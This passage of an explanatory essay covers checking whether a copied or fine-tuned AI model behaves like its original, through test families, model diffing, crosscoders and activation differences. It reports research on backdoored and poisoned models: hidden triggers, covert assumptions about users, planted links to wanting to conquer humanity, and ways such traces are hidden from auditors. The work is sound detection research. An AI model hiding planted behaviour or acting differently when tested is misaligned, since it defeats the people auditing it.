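where μ is the overall average, ν_s is how much better or worse the system is in general, ν_i is how easy the test is, and ν_si is how well this system does on this test in particular. If the original and the copy take the same tests, ν_i cancels out of the difference between them. The term ν_si doesn't cancel, and it shrinks only as the tester averages over more tests.

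A fixed number of questions gives a more precise estimate of the average gap in accuracy between original and copy when the questions are spread over many families. Suppose the gap varies from family to family with a standard deviation of 3 points. If 12% of answers flip, the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 35 points. A thousand questions from one random family then estimate the average gap over all families with a standard error of √(3² + 35²/1,000), or 3.2 points, and adding more questions from that family can't bring the error below 3 points. Fifty questions from each of 20 random families give a standard error of √(3²/20 + 35²/1,000), or 1.3 points.

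Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured such effects in 30,859 attempts at tasks from 22 agent benchmarks. They define reliability as the share of variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its outputs into actions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for models across scaffolds. A customer who swaps a model but keeps the scaffold can therefore rely on the scores much more than one who plans to change both.

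Adding more tasks of the same kind would help little. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10. If the aim is to rank models across varied tasks, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The calculation treats the nine benchmarks as a random sample of the agent benchmarks now in use, but the leaderboard's organisers chose them, so the projection may be too optimistic for tasks unlike those in the nine.

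The judge can also be a facet. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) considers benchmarks scored by a language model, where each judge may favour some systems over others. If this favouritism has a standard deviation of 2 points and the tester uses one judge, the smallest difference the tester can reliably detect between two systems is at least 1.96 × √(2 × 2²), or 5.5 points, however many questions the benchmark has. Adding a second judge reduces this error.

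Two reports about the same benchmark can also make claims about different sets of questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on all questions like them. Estimates of the second have wider confidence intervals because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be chosen for the benchmark. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set.

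The guarantee for an average over families is much looser than the zero-mismatch limit. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality to argue that testing on many independently drawn tasks gives stronger guarantees for unseen ones. For 20 families scored from 0 to 1, the inequality puts the true average within 0.30 of the observed one with 95% confidence. The range is wide because the inequality assumes nothing about how the scores vary between 0 and 1.

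### Holding some families back

A supplier who sees the test families can fix the copy's failures on them, or make twenty copies and offer the one that scores best. The school can measure how much of the match is due to such fixes or selection by holding some families back. It draws 30 families at random, gives the supplier 20, and keeps the other 10 secret until the supplier has delivered a final copy.

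Suppose the copy matches on 19 of the 20 visible families and on 6 of the 10 hidden ones. The hidden families give a fair estimate of the mismatch rate in the rest of the universe, which is 40%. With only ten families, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. If all ten hidden families had matched, the rate would be below 25.9% with 95% confidence. The 20 visible families can't lower this limit, because the supplier may have fitted the copy to them.

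Holding back individual questions is easier than holding back a whole family of questions, but it tests less. If the supplier sees half of the multiplication questions and the copy also matches the original on the other half, the school learns that the copy didn't merely store answers, but it learns nothing about flattery because all the questions tested multiplication.

Each hidden family works only once, because when the school rejects a copy over it and tells the supplier why, the supplier can repair that family too. Even a rejection without a reason gives the supplier some information, and a supplier who submits fifty copies will eventually have one that passes by luck.

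A tester who has kept the scores of many earlier copies can use them to estimate how well a match usually carries over to hidden families for copies made in the same way. For each copy, she can treat a random third of the families as hidden, then check how often copies that matched on the rest also matched on the hidden third. Wang applied the same idea to rankings of unrelated models by randomly splitting a suite into halves, and found that the leading model usually changed between them.

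### Choosing tests that overlap least

When a suite has too many tests to run on every copy, greedy selection is a common way to shorten it. It first picks the test that best predicts all the scores, then repeatedly adds the test that most improves the prediction.

Suppose the school has four tests. Across the tutors on the market, scores for multiplication correlate with scores for division at 0.9, and scores for praising wrong working correlate with scores for giving in to pressure at 0.6. The other correlations are zero. Each test has a variance of 1, so there are 4 units of variance to cover. A test covers its own unit plus its squared correlation with each other test. The table shows how much each test would add at each step.

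| Test | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.81 | chosen | chosen |
| Division | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Praise for wrong working | 1.36 | 1.36 | chosen |
| Giving in to pressure | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

Multiplication and division tie at step 1, and the school picks multiplication. Division would then add only 0.19, so the school picks praise at step 2 and reaches 3.17 of 4 units, or 79%. At step 3 it picks giving in to pressure and reaches 95%, leaving division out.

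Wang applied a version of this to the stronger half of the models scored on the 12-benchmark suite. Seven benchmarks covered 90% of the variance. Four of them (MuSR, MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K) were selected in nearly every rerun on resampled data. Subsets chosen using models from one period kept at least 93% of their coverage on models from another.

However, coverage doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Greedy selection reproduced the full ranking better than random selection with two benchmarks (Kendall's τ of 0.71 against 0.53), but no better with seven (0.876 against an average of 0.887).

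Wang also claims to prove that greedy selection always reaches at least 63% of the coverage of the best subset of the same size. The proof assumes that a test never adds more coverage after other tests have been chosen than it would alone, but this can fail. It fails, for example, with ten tests of arithmetic, one of reading, and one that measures both equally, if reading and arithmetic ability are unrelated. By Wang's measure, the reading test alone covers 14% of the variance, but it adds 20% after the mixed test, because a model's arithmetic ability can be worked out from the two scores together. The guarantee is unnecessary for choosing seven of twelve benchmarks, since a computer can try all 792 subsets.

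A more serious limit is that the calculation uses only existing scores. The 90% refers to variance among those 12 benchmarks, none of which tests whether a model flatters people. Adding a flattery test would change the percentages, but the old table gives no indication that one is missing. Wang checked whether the table could predict which of 27 outside evaluations would change the ranking most. The correlation was 0.38, just short of statistical significance, and the prediction relied on models' existing results on those evaluations.

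For copies, the table should also have different rows. Each row should list the changes in score between an earlier original and its copy, instead of the scores of an unrelated tutor. Greedy selection would then pick the tests that cover how earlier copies differed from their originals, and it might include division again.

### Searching for the largest disagreement

A computer can also search directly for the input that best reveals a difference between the original and the copy. This is the input x that maximises some distance, such as total variation, between the original's output distribution P(y | x) and the copy's, Q(y | x). The method comes from research on vision.

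In *Maximum Differentiation (MAD) Competition* (2008), Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli described a way to compare two formulas that predict how good a distorted photograph looks to people. A computer adjusts the pixels of a distorted photograph in small steps to make the first formula's rating as high as possible while holding the second's constant. It then starts again from the same photograph and makes the first rating as low as possible, still holding the second constant. This produces two pictures that the second formula rates as equal. If one looks much worse to people, the second formula is wrong. Some pairs had the same mean squared error, the standard measure of distortion at the time, but looked very different.

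In the matrix account's terms, the computer moves along a surface where one score stays the same. Two well-chosen pictures can then refute a formula that did well on thousands of ordinary photographs.

Tal Golan, Prasad Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Controversial Stimuli*. Networks of different designs may all classify ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so testing them on those digits can't show which one classifies images most like people do. The researchers made images that one network confidently classified as, say, a 3 and another as a 7, and asked people what they saw. They did the same with small photographs of objects. Networks that model what each kind of image looks like, as well as learning to label it, predicted people's answers best, though no network fully explained them.

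A related method uses metamers, a term from colour vision for lights that have different spectra but look identical. They look identical because the eye reduces every spectrum to the responses of three kinds of cone, and the difference between them lies in the eye's null space. In *Model Metamers Reveal Divergent Invariances Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks by changing an image or sound until the network's internal response at some stage matched its response to a natural one.

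When a metamer was generated to match a natural picture at a late stage of a network, people often couldn't recognise it. The network responded in the same way to the picture and to an apparently meaningless pattern. Other networks often failed to recognise the pattern too, which suggests that some of what each network ignores is specific to it. How recognisable a network's metamers were had little to do with how well it did on the usual comparisons with the brain, so a network could do well on those comparisons and still ignore differences that are obvious to people.

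### Looking for patterns in the outputs of language models

These methods change an image by tiny amounts and follow the direction in which disagreement grows. Text can't be changed that gradually, since a word is either there or not, and many suppliers don't reveal the weights needed to calculate a direction. The inputs with the greatest disagreement may also be gibberish that no user would type. Testers of language models therefore usually give both systems many real texts and look for patterns in where the models differ. Model diffing is the general name for methods of looking for differences between two models without specifying those differences in advance.

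In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared how well two language models predict each word in about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and articles. They described each word by 768 numbers that represent its meaning and context, plus the probability each model gave it. They then grouped similar words using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites such a list as a few active features out of thousands. They kept the groups in which one model clearly did better and had another language model label each one.

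Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, differed by less than 0.1 in perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, at each of two sizes. At 7 billion parameters, Llama scored 9.86 and OLMo 9.80. Yet comparing them produced more distinct groups than any other comparison in the study. The Llama models were better at predicting tabs and quotation marks, and the OLMo models at commas and semicolons. These differences are trivial for most users, but the perplexity scores would have hidden serious ones in the same way.

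*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between models using only their replies. Both start from 1,000 prompts that real users sent to chatbots. In the first method, a language model reads each pair of replies and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and the language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". In the second method, another model reads all the replies, and a sparse autoencoder finds features that are active more often in one system's replies than in the other's.

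The researchers tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using an AI judge that didn't know which model each hypothesis referred to. They measured each hypothesis's frequency, which is the share of prompts it applies to, and its accuracy, which is how often it points to the right model on those prompts. Earlier work had combined the two into one number, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, but so does one that always applies and is right only 55% of the time. The first might describe a rare but dangerous habit, while the second is barely better than guessing. Other language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was.

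In the first experiment, one of the two models was trained further on risky financial advice, of a kind that also makes a model give harmful advice on other subjects. Both methods found the harmful advice. One hypothesis about it had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. By the zero-failure formula, 17 correct results out of 17 show only that the true accuracy is above about 84%. The language-model method also found that the altered model's replies were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496.

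In the second experiment, researchers trained a model to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both methods failed to detect this. The model showed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were suitable for revealing it. Even on those, both models assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Another 513 suitable prompts from a larger collection gave the same result. Both methods reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive replies, so a tester would have known that the model had changed, but not that it now assumed its user was a woman.

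The third experiment compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the case closest to what a customer faces when a supplier updates a model. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of replies, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The hypotheses averaged 63% accuracy for one method and 72% for the other, compared with more than 87% in the other two experiments. Differences between ordinary versions seem harder to describe than the effects of deliberately altering a model.

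The two methods did about equally well. The language model tended to describe behaviour ("uses tables"), while the autoencoder pointed to symbols ("uses more vertical bars and hyphens"). Kempf and colleagues also tried something closer to the search for maximum disagreement. They fed the same reply to both Gemini versions and divided the KL divergence at each token by the sum of the two distributions' entropies, so that tokens where both models were just uncertain wouldn't rank high. They then let each model continue from the highest-scoring tokens. Most of the differences they found were in formatting, such as one dollar sign or two around a formula, so the largest disagreement in probability is apparently often unimportant.

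### Measuring a difference once someone has named it

If a search suggests that the copy flatters unhappy pupils more than the original does, the school needs to know how often this happens. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes tests for any trait the user describes. One AI agent works out what the description means, and another invents scenarios that might bring out the trait. A third simulates the user and any software tools while the tested model responds. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the trait, and Bloom reports the share that scored 7 or more.

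To check Bloom, Gupta and colleagues gave ordinary Claude models hidden instructions to show one of ten quirks, such as growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the unaltered one for every quirk except self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often. The best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. These are good results, but an explicit instruction to behave oddly probably has a stronger effect than quantisation or a version change would.

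Whether a test finds a difference can depend on which model plays the user. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, the cheerful model scored about 6 points above the ordinary one. When GPT-5 did, the gap was about 1 point, and a school using GPT-5 might have concluded that the two matched. Bloom also writes new scenarios each time, so the original and the copy may not get the same ones. For single questions, a tester can fix the wording and compare answers item by item to detect flips.

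Such tests are now quick to write, and Gupta and colleagues produced suites for four traits in a few days. Running them takes more resources, since three suites of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four traits require 19,200 conversations. They recommend a companion tool, Petri, for exploring a model without a particular trait in mind, and suggest using Bloom afterwards to measure what Petri finds. Bloom can extend a suite only in directions that a person or a search has already identified.

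### False discoveries

A search for the largest difference between two systems always returns something, even if the systems are identical. Suppose each of 10,000 questions has two possible answers, and both systems give each answer half the time. The tester collects five replies per question from each system. The chance that each system gives the same answer all five times, but the two systems' answers differ, is 2 × (1/32)², or 1 in 512. About 20 of the questions will therefore show complete disagreement by luck. Asking those 20 questions again would show that most of the disagreements were due to chance.

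If a program proposes 40 differences and the tester checks each at the 5% significance level, about two will pass even if none is real. Tjuatja and Neubig tested their method, BehaviorBox, by choosing eight strings from the groups it had found and predicting which of two models would write each one more often. Six of the predicted differences were significant at the 5% level. A strict correction for eight tests lowers the threshold to 0.6%, and only three of the six still pass. The other three may well be real, since all six were in the predicted direction, but the evidence for them is weak.

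A simple control is to run the whole search on two sets of replies from the original. Any differences it reports are false positives, and their number shows how many to expect when comparing the original with the copy. Checking on new prompts, as Kempf and colleagues did, removes hypotheses that fit only the prompts that suggested them, but it doesn't remove the judge's errors. Their judge counted nearly the same remark about modest clothing, "especially for women", as evidence of a female user in one reply and as neutral in another. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares internal features instead of replies, also treats its findings as a first step that needs validation.

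These checks don't measure how many differences a search missed. A tester can estimate the share it missed by planting known differences, as in the experiments with altered models, but the estimate applies only to differences like the planted ones.

### Behaviour too rare to find

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in N inputs, a tester needs about 3N random inputs. If the behaviour occurs once in a million messages, the tester needs about three million messages, and a person or an automated judge has to read both systems' replies to each one.

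A tester who can name the situation can detect much rarer differences by testing it directly than by sampling messages at random. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks where a classmate lives. A random sample of 3,000 messages will probably contain none of these requests. But the school can write 3,000 of them. If the copy refuses every one that the original refuses, the two disagree on less than 0.1% of such requests, or at most one in ten million of all messages, provided that the school's requests resemble the ones pupils send.

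Neither approach can feasibly find a trigger that the testers don't already know, like the phrase in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment. If such a phrase consists of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million per second would take about three million years. A directed search helps only if part of the phrase already makes the copy and the original disagree. If they behave identically until the phrase is complete, the search can't distinguish four correct words from none.

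## Comparing internal workings and responses to further training

A tester may compare two systems by all the methods described so far and find nothing. Kempf and colleagues failed to find one model's hidden assumption that its user is a woman, and they point out that no method limited to outputs can find a difference that doesn't appear in them. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a developer can plant some differences that no feasible number of queries will find. A system that can recognise tests may also behave differently in them than in ordinary use. With more access, a tester can compare the two systems' weights and internal activity, or train both further and see whether they change in the same way.

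### When the weights are the same

If the copy has exactly the same weights as the original, the two agree on every input, including inputs that nobody would think of trying, so their behavior doesn't need to be tested. For example, if the original has a hidden trigger phrase, the same phrase works on the copy. The tester can check that the weights are the same by calculating a hash of each file, a short string that in practice matches only if the files are identical.

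Software and settings can still cause differences. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two software packages that add in different orders can therefore choose different tokens when two candidates nearly tie, after which the rest of the reply may diverge. Karvonen and colleagues found that changing packages can matter about as much as one form of quantisation. The temperature, the supplier's standing instructions and any rule that sends some requests to another model must also match.

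Models with different hashes can still behave the same. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the file but leaves the outputs the same apart from rounding. The tester also needs to know that the supplier is running the file it supplied for the check.

A quantised or fine-tuned copy will have a different hash from the original. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives billions of numbers, and it is hard to tell from them what the copy does differently. Researchers therefore often compare activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer as it reads a text.

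### A shared dictionary of features

Activations from two different models can't be subtracted directly, because one model may produce 4,000 numbers per token and the other 3,000, and the 57th number in one has no connection with the 57th in the other. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single dictionary of features that describes both models. In the school's case, one feature might be active when a pupil makes a mistake, and another when a pupil is upset.

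Each feature i has a strength fᵢ, which the two models share, and two directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B. Both models read the same text. At each token, the crosscoder calculates the strengths from both sets of activations, keeps only the largest few, and tries to rebuild each model's activations from them:

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ.

Training adjusts the dictionary to make the total error, |xᴬ − x̂ᴬ|² + |xᴮ − x̂ᴮ|², as small as possible. The researcher can then compare the lengths of a feature's two directions by calculating

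R = |dᵢᴬ| / (|dᵢᴬ| + |dᵢᴮ|).

A feature that both models use equally has R = 0.5. If a feature's direction has length 0.9 in model A and 0.1 in model B, R is 0.9, and the feature belongs mainly to A.

A shared feature reduces the error for both models at once, so training favours shared features over exclusive ones. To counter this, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* divides the dictionary into one set for features exclusive to A, one for features exclusive to B and one for shared features. Features reserved for A have no direction in B, so they can only help rebuild A's activations. In simulations where the researchers knew which features were exclusive, this version found more of them than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually also produced more false positives.

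Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared two pairs of real models with different designs, using 100 million pairs of activations for each crosscoder. The first pair was Llama 3.1 8B, from America's Meta, and Qwen3 8B, from China's Alibaba. Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for the party's positions on Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In the second pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen had its own feature for alignment with the party.

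Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features, but not the copyright feature. The copyright feature is therefore the study's best evidence that a crosscoder can find a difference nobody had thought to test for.

They checked that these features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes its reply. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when they added the party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Subtracting the copyright feature stopped GPT-OSS from refusing, although the text it produced was mostly invented, not copied from the real work.

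To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's and used it to translate the feature's direction. They steered each model with its own version of the direction, and an AI judge rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, and all the main features scored 5, the maximum. This shows that the linear translation failed, but the other model may still represent the same idea differently. They note that Llama has learned about the Chinese Communist Party's views but has no matching direction for them.

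They also warn that most features their method marks as exclusive don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend it for initial screening, followed by steering and ordinary tests. The results also vary with the random seed. When they trained the crosscoder three times with different seeds, the broad party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ in that way.

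However, in preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found that the method can struggle to isolate differences between a model and its own fine-tuned version, the kind of comparison that matters most for copies. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a variant designed for narrow fine-tuning. It found at least one feature that influenced the trained behaviour in each of the ten fine-tuned models tested, while three existing methods did so in four to six. By the zero-failure formula, ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if we treat the ten models as a random sample.

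### Traces of narrow training

When the copy is a fine-tuned version of the original, the two sets of activations usually correspond position by position, so a tester can subtract them directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this on text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

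δⱼ = (1/N) Σ (h′ⱼ − hⱼ),

where h is the original's activation at token j, h′ is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over the N texts. Averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each text. If the difference consists of a constant shift plus variation between texts, averaging 10,000 texts makes the variation 100 times smaller and leaves the shift unchanged.

To interpret the shift, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", so the activations showed a preference that a person reading the training data would almost certainly have missed. The researchers also used the shift to steer models' replies. The steered replies of a model trained on false facts about baking cakes turned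 into baking instructions.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent used the words and the steered replies to guess what each model had been fine-tuned for. It could also send five prompts to the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models and most of the details for 30%. A second agent, which could send 50 prompts but had no information about activations, identified the general purpose for 39% and most of the details for 1%.

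The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards cakes. When the researchers removed the shift from three models, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

If this explanation is right, more varied training should leave weaker traces, and it did. General training for conversation left little or no trace. For models trained on false facts, adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the trace, and when the amounts were equal, the agents no longer identified the topic reliably. A supplier who mixes ordinary text into the training data, for whatever reason, may therefore hide the trace.

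Comparing outputs can be more sensitive than comparing activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens. It found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. A tester with access to those scores should probably try comparing them before anything more complicated.

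Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the way a model acquires a habit affects how easily the habit can be read from the model's activations. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turns to the military. They adjusted the amount of training so that, within each group, nearly all the models showed the habit about equally often. Some models' habits were still much easier to detect than others', and no training method consistently produced the habits that were easiest or hardest to detect.

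Habits were much harder to identify from the internal workings of distilled models. Szablewski and colleagues trained student models on the replies of teacher models that already had a habit and were of a different design. One of the tools they used, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in the students, although the students showed the habit about as often as their teachers did. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on unnatural text leaves a signature, and that a student doesn't acquire that signature if it sees the habit only among a teacher's ordinary replies. If so, a distilled copy can acquire its teacher's habit with hardly any of the traces that these tools detect.

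They also found that mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the habit substantially harder to find in two and easier in two, with little difference in the other four. The two studies used different models and tools, so the effect of mixing probably depends on which are used. Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about a billion parameters, and larger models may give different results.

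Two results are more encouraging for someone checking a copy. The methods that Szablewski and colleagues used generally worked better when they could compare a model with a reference, and a tester who has the original can usually use it as that reference. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalysed 19 of the same models and found that a simple tool that converts activations directly into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). A good copy keeps that knowledge, so its habits may be easier to identify than those of a damaged one, though 19 small models are limited evidence.

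These experiments provide little evidence about hidden triggers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that Minder and colleagues tested models with a narrow topic or habit, but none whose behaviour depends on a trigger. The insecure-code model that misbehaves only after a particular phrase might leave a similar trace, but their results don't establish that.

### Behaviour that further training brings out

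Many customers fine-tune a model after they receive it. Even if a copy matches its original on delivery, fine-tuning may change the two differently. Hahm and colleagues showed this by planting links between behaviours.

The researchers wrote about three fictitious characters, each with two unrelated behaviours. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. For each character, they generated 1,000 documents, such as encyclopaedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels, and mixed them with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, to predict this text, as in a model's initial training.

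The documents had almost no visible effect on the models' behaviour. Hahm and colleagues asked ten questions about each behaviour, such as what the model's favourite tree was, and repeated each question ten times. None of the 100 replies showed the second behaviour of the pair for any of the characters. General abilities, measured only for Qwen, hardly changed either. Its accuracy rose from 90.3% to between 91.0% and 92.1% on a set of mathematics problems, and fell from 72.5% to between 70.3% and 72.1% on MMLU-Pro.

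The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first behaviour. The second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the model and the character. Models trained to say that owls are the best animals began to name the acacia as their favourite tree. Models trained to talk like a rubber duck began telling users to let their friendships go. In models that hadn't read the documents, the second behaviour stayed at 0% after the same fine-tuning. Two other AI judges found the same pattern when they rated the same replies.

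If the untouched Qwen is the original and the Qwen that read about Acaciawl is the copy, the two match even on a test family aimed at the right trait. When a tester asks both about their favourite trees, neither shows a preference for acacias. In most of the earlier examples, though, the difference would have appeared as soon as the tester asked the right question.

The two models probably already behave differently in some respects. A question about Acaciawl itself would probably distinguish them, since only one was trained on text about it, but the tester would have to know the name. As with the insecure-code model, a test of output distributions might also show that someone had trained the copy further, but it would not show the tester what to look for.

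In principle, two models can behave identically on every input and still respond differently to training. Suppose a tutor model and its copy each have two internal settings, s₁ and s₂, both at 0. In the original, friendliness equals s₁ and flattery equals s₂. In the copy, friendliness and flattery both equal s₁. Neither tutor shows any friendliness or flattery yet. If both are then trained to be friendlier, s₁ rises to 1 in each. The original's flattery stays at 0, while the copy's rises to 1. Comparing their earlier replies could not have predicted this, because the tutors differed only in how their settings were connected to these traits.

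### Selective and indirect links

How often the second behaviour appeared depended on which behaviour the models were fine-tuned on. Hahm and colleagues also trained the Qwen models on behaviours that resembled the first one, such as preferring eagles to other animals. The second behaviour then appeared in at most 10% of replies, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the character's own behaviour.

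The researchers also tested whether links between behaviours can form a chain. For each character, they added 1,000 documents that paired its second behaviour with a third. One model had read documents pairing owls with acacias, and others pairing acacias with the Korean city of Gumi. After further training on owls alone, it named Gumi as its favourite city. An AI judge checked all 8,098 documents in the three collections and found none that described the first and third behaviours together.

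| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained | Prefers owls | Is interested in quantum mechanics | Explains science like a rubber duck |
| Second behaviour | Prefers acacias | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages human friendships |
| Second behaviour after similar training | 0% (cats), 9% (eagles) | 0% (AI), 10% (chemistry) | 0% (teacher), 4% (Mickey Mouse) |
| Second behaviour after a prompt alone | 56% | 47% | 45% |
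| Third behaviour after training on the first | 100% (Gumi) | 71% (a structure around the star Polaris) | 64% (whisky as a present) |

A supplier who inspects each training document separately would miss a chain like this, and so would a customer who tries one convenient kind of fine-tuning and sees nothing unusual.

As the fourth row shows, the second behaviour can appear without further training. When the researchers told the models that they had a strong preference for owls, for example, acacias appeared in about half of the replies on average. The exact wording made a large difference. Three similar instructions about quantum mechanics brought out the wish to conquer humanity in 58%, 62% and 21% of replies. The same prompts produced neither behaviour in models that hadn't been trained on the documents.

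Steering had a similar effect. Adding the direction for the first behaviour to the activations brought out the second in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of replies for the three characters. These are the best results from many settings, each tested with only ten replies, so they are probably somewhat too high. But the second behaviour never appeared under steering in a model that hadn't read the documents. In models that had read them, it still appeared after the researchers removed the part of the first direction that overlapped with the second, so that overlap can't fully explain the link.

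Some links worked in only one direction. Owls appeared in every reply after training on acacias, and quantum mechanics appeared in 97% of replies after training on world conquest. But training a model to discourage friendships never made it talk like a rubber duck. The plain style of the training replies about friendship may have taught the model not to use the duck's voice.

Hahm and colleagues prevented the second behaviour by first training the model against it. That behaviour then appeared 0% of the time for all three characters, while the first behaviour still appeared almost every time. But the training required 1,000 examples of the second behaviour, so the method works only when somebody already knows that the two behaviours are linked.

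The experiment is artificial in one important way, because the instructions for writing the documents explicitly linked the character's two traits. They described a preference for owls and acacias as a marker of Acaciawl, and added that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Ordinary text rarely links two traits so insistently, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form in realistic large-scale training. The insecure-code and warm models suggest that some links exist without anyone deliberately creating them, but nobody knows how common they are.

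The experiment shows that two models can behave alike now, as far as direct questions can show, and still respond differently to further training or prompting. A school that plans to fine-tune its tutor on its own worksheets should therefore fine-tune both the original and the copy on them, then rerun the test suite. It should also fine-tune the original twice with different random seeds, to see how much two runs differ when the starting model is the same. An easier first check is to prompt both models to show the behaviour that the fine-tuning will encourage. Either result applies only to the kind of change the school tried, because training on eagles revealed very little about what training on owls would do.

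### Crab neurons under heat

The neuroscientist Eve Marder and her colleagues have found a comparable pattern in a small group of neurons that produce rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that many of the properties that shape these rhythms vary two- to sixfold between animals. All healthy crabs still produce good enough rhythms, and the differences in how they do it appear only under extreme conditions.

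Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, heated the isolated pacemaker neurons of 14 crabs. Between 11 and 19°C, the rhythms sped up, and the variation between animals didn't change significantly. At higher temperatures, three pacemakers kept speeding up all the way to 31°C, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. The researchers also built simple mathematical models of the pacemaker, and even models that behaved very similarly at 11°C diverged greatly at higher temperatures. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports that the same neurons in another crab species also behave very differently from animal to animal at high temperatures.

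The crabs in these experiments may have differed in many ways at once. Morozova, Newstein and colleagues (2022) directly controlled the mechanism by which neurons alternate in *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*. They used a computer to simulate connections between pairs of crab neurons, so that each neuron inhibited the other and the two fired in turn. In one mechanism, called release, the active neuron's voltage drops until it no longer inhibits its partner. In the other, called escape, the silent neuron recovers despite the inhibition and shuts the active one down.

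At some settings of the simulated currents, the escape and release mechanisms didn't differ significantly in measures such as rhythm speed and spikes per burst. They did differ in the share of each cycle that a neuron spent active, which was about 20% for escape and 42% for release. Even so, Morozova and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify the mechanism from ordinary firing alone. Heating distinguished the two, because escape circuits withstood it well and release circuits often lost their rhythm.

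Heating a circuit is more like prompting a model than fine-tuning it, because the pacemakers that stopped when heated resume their rhythm once they cool, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its new weights.
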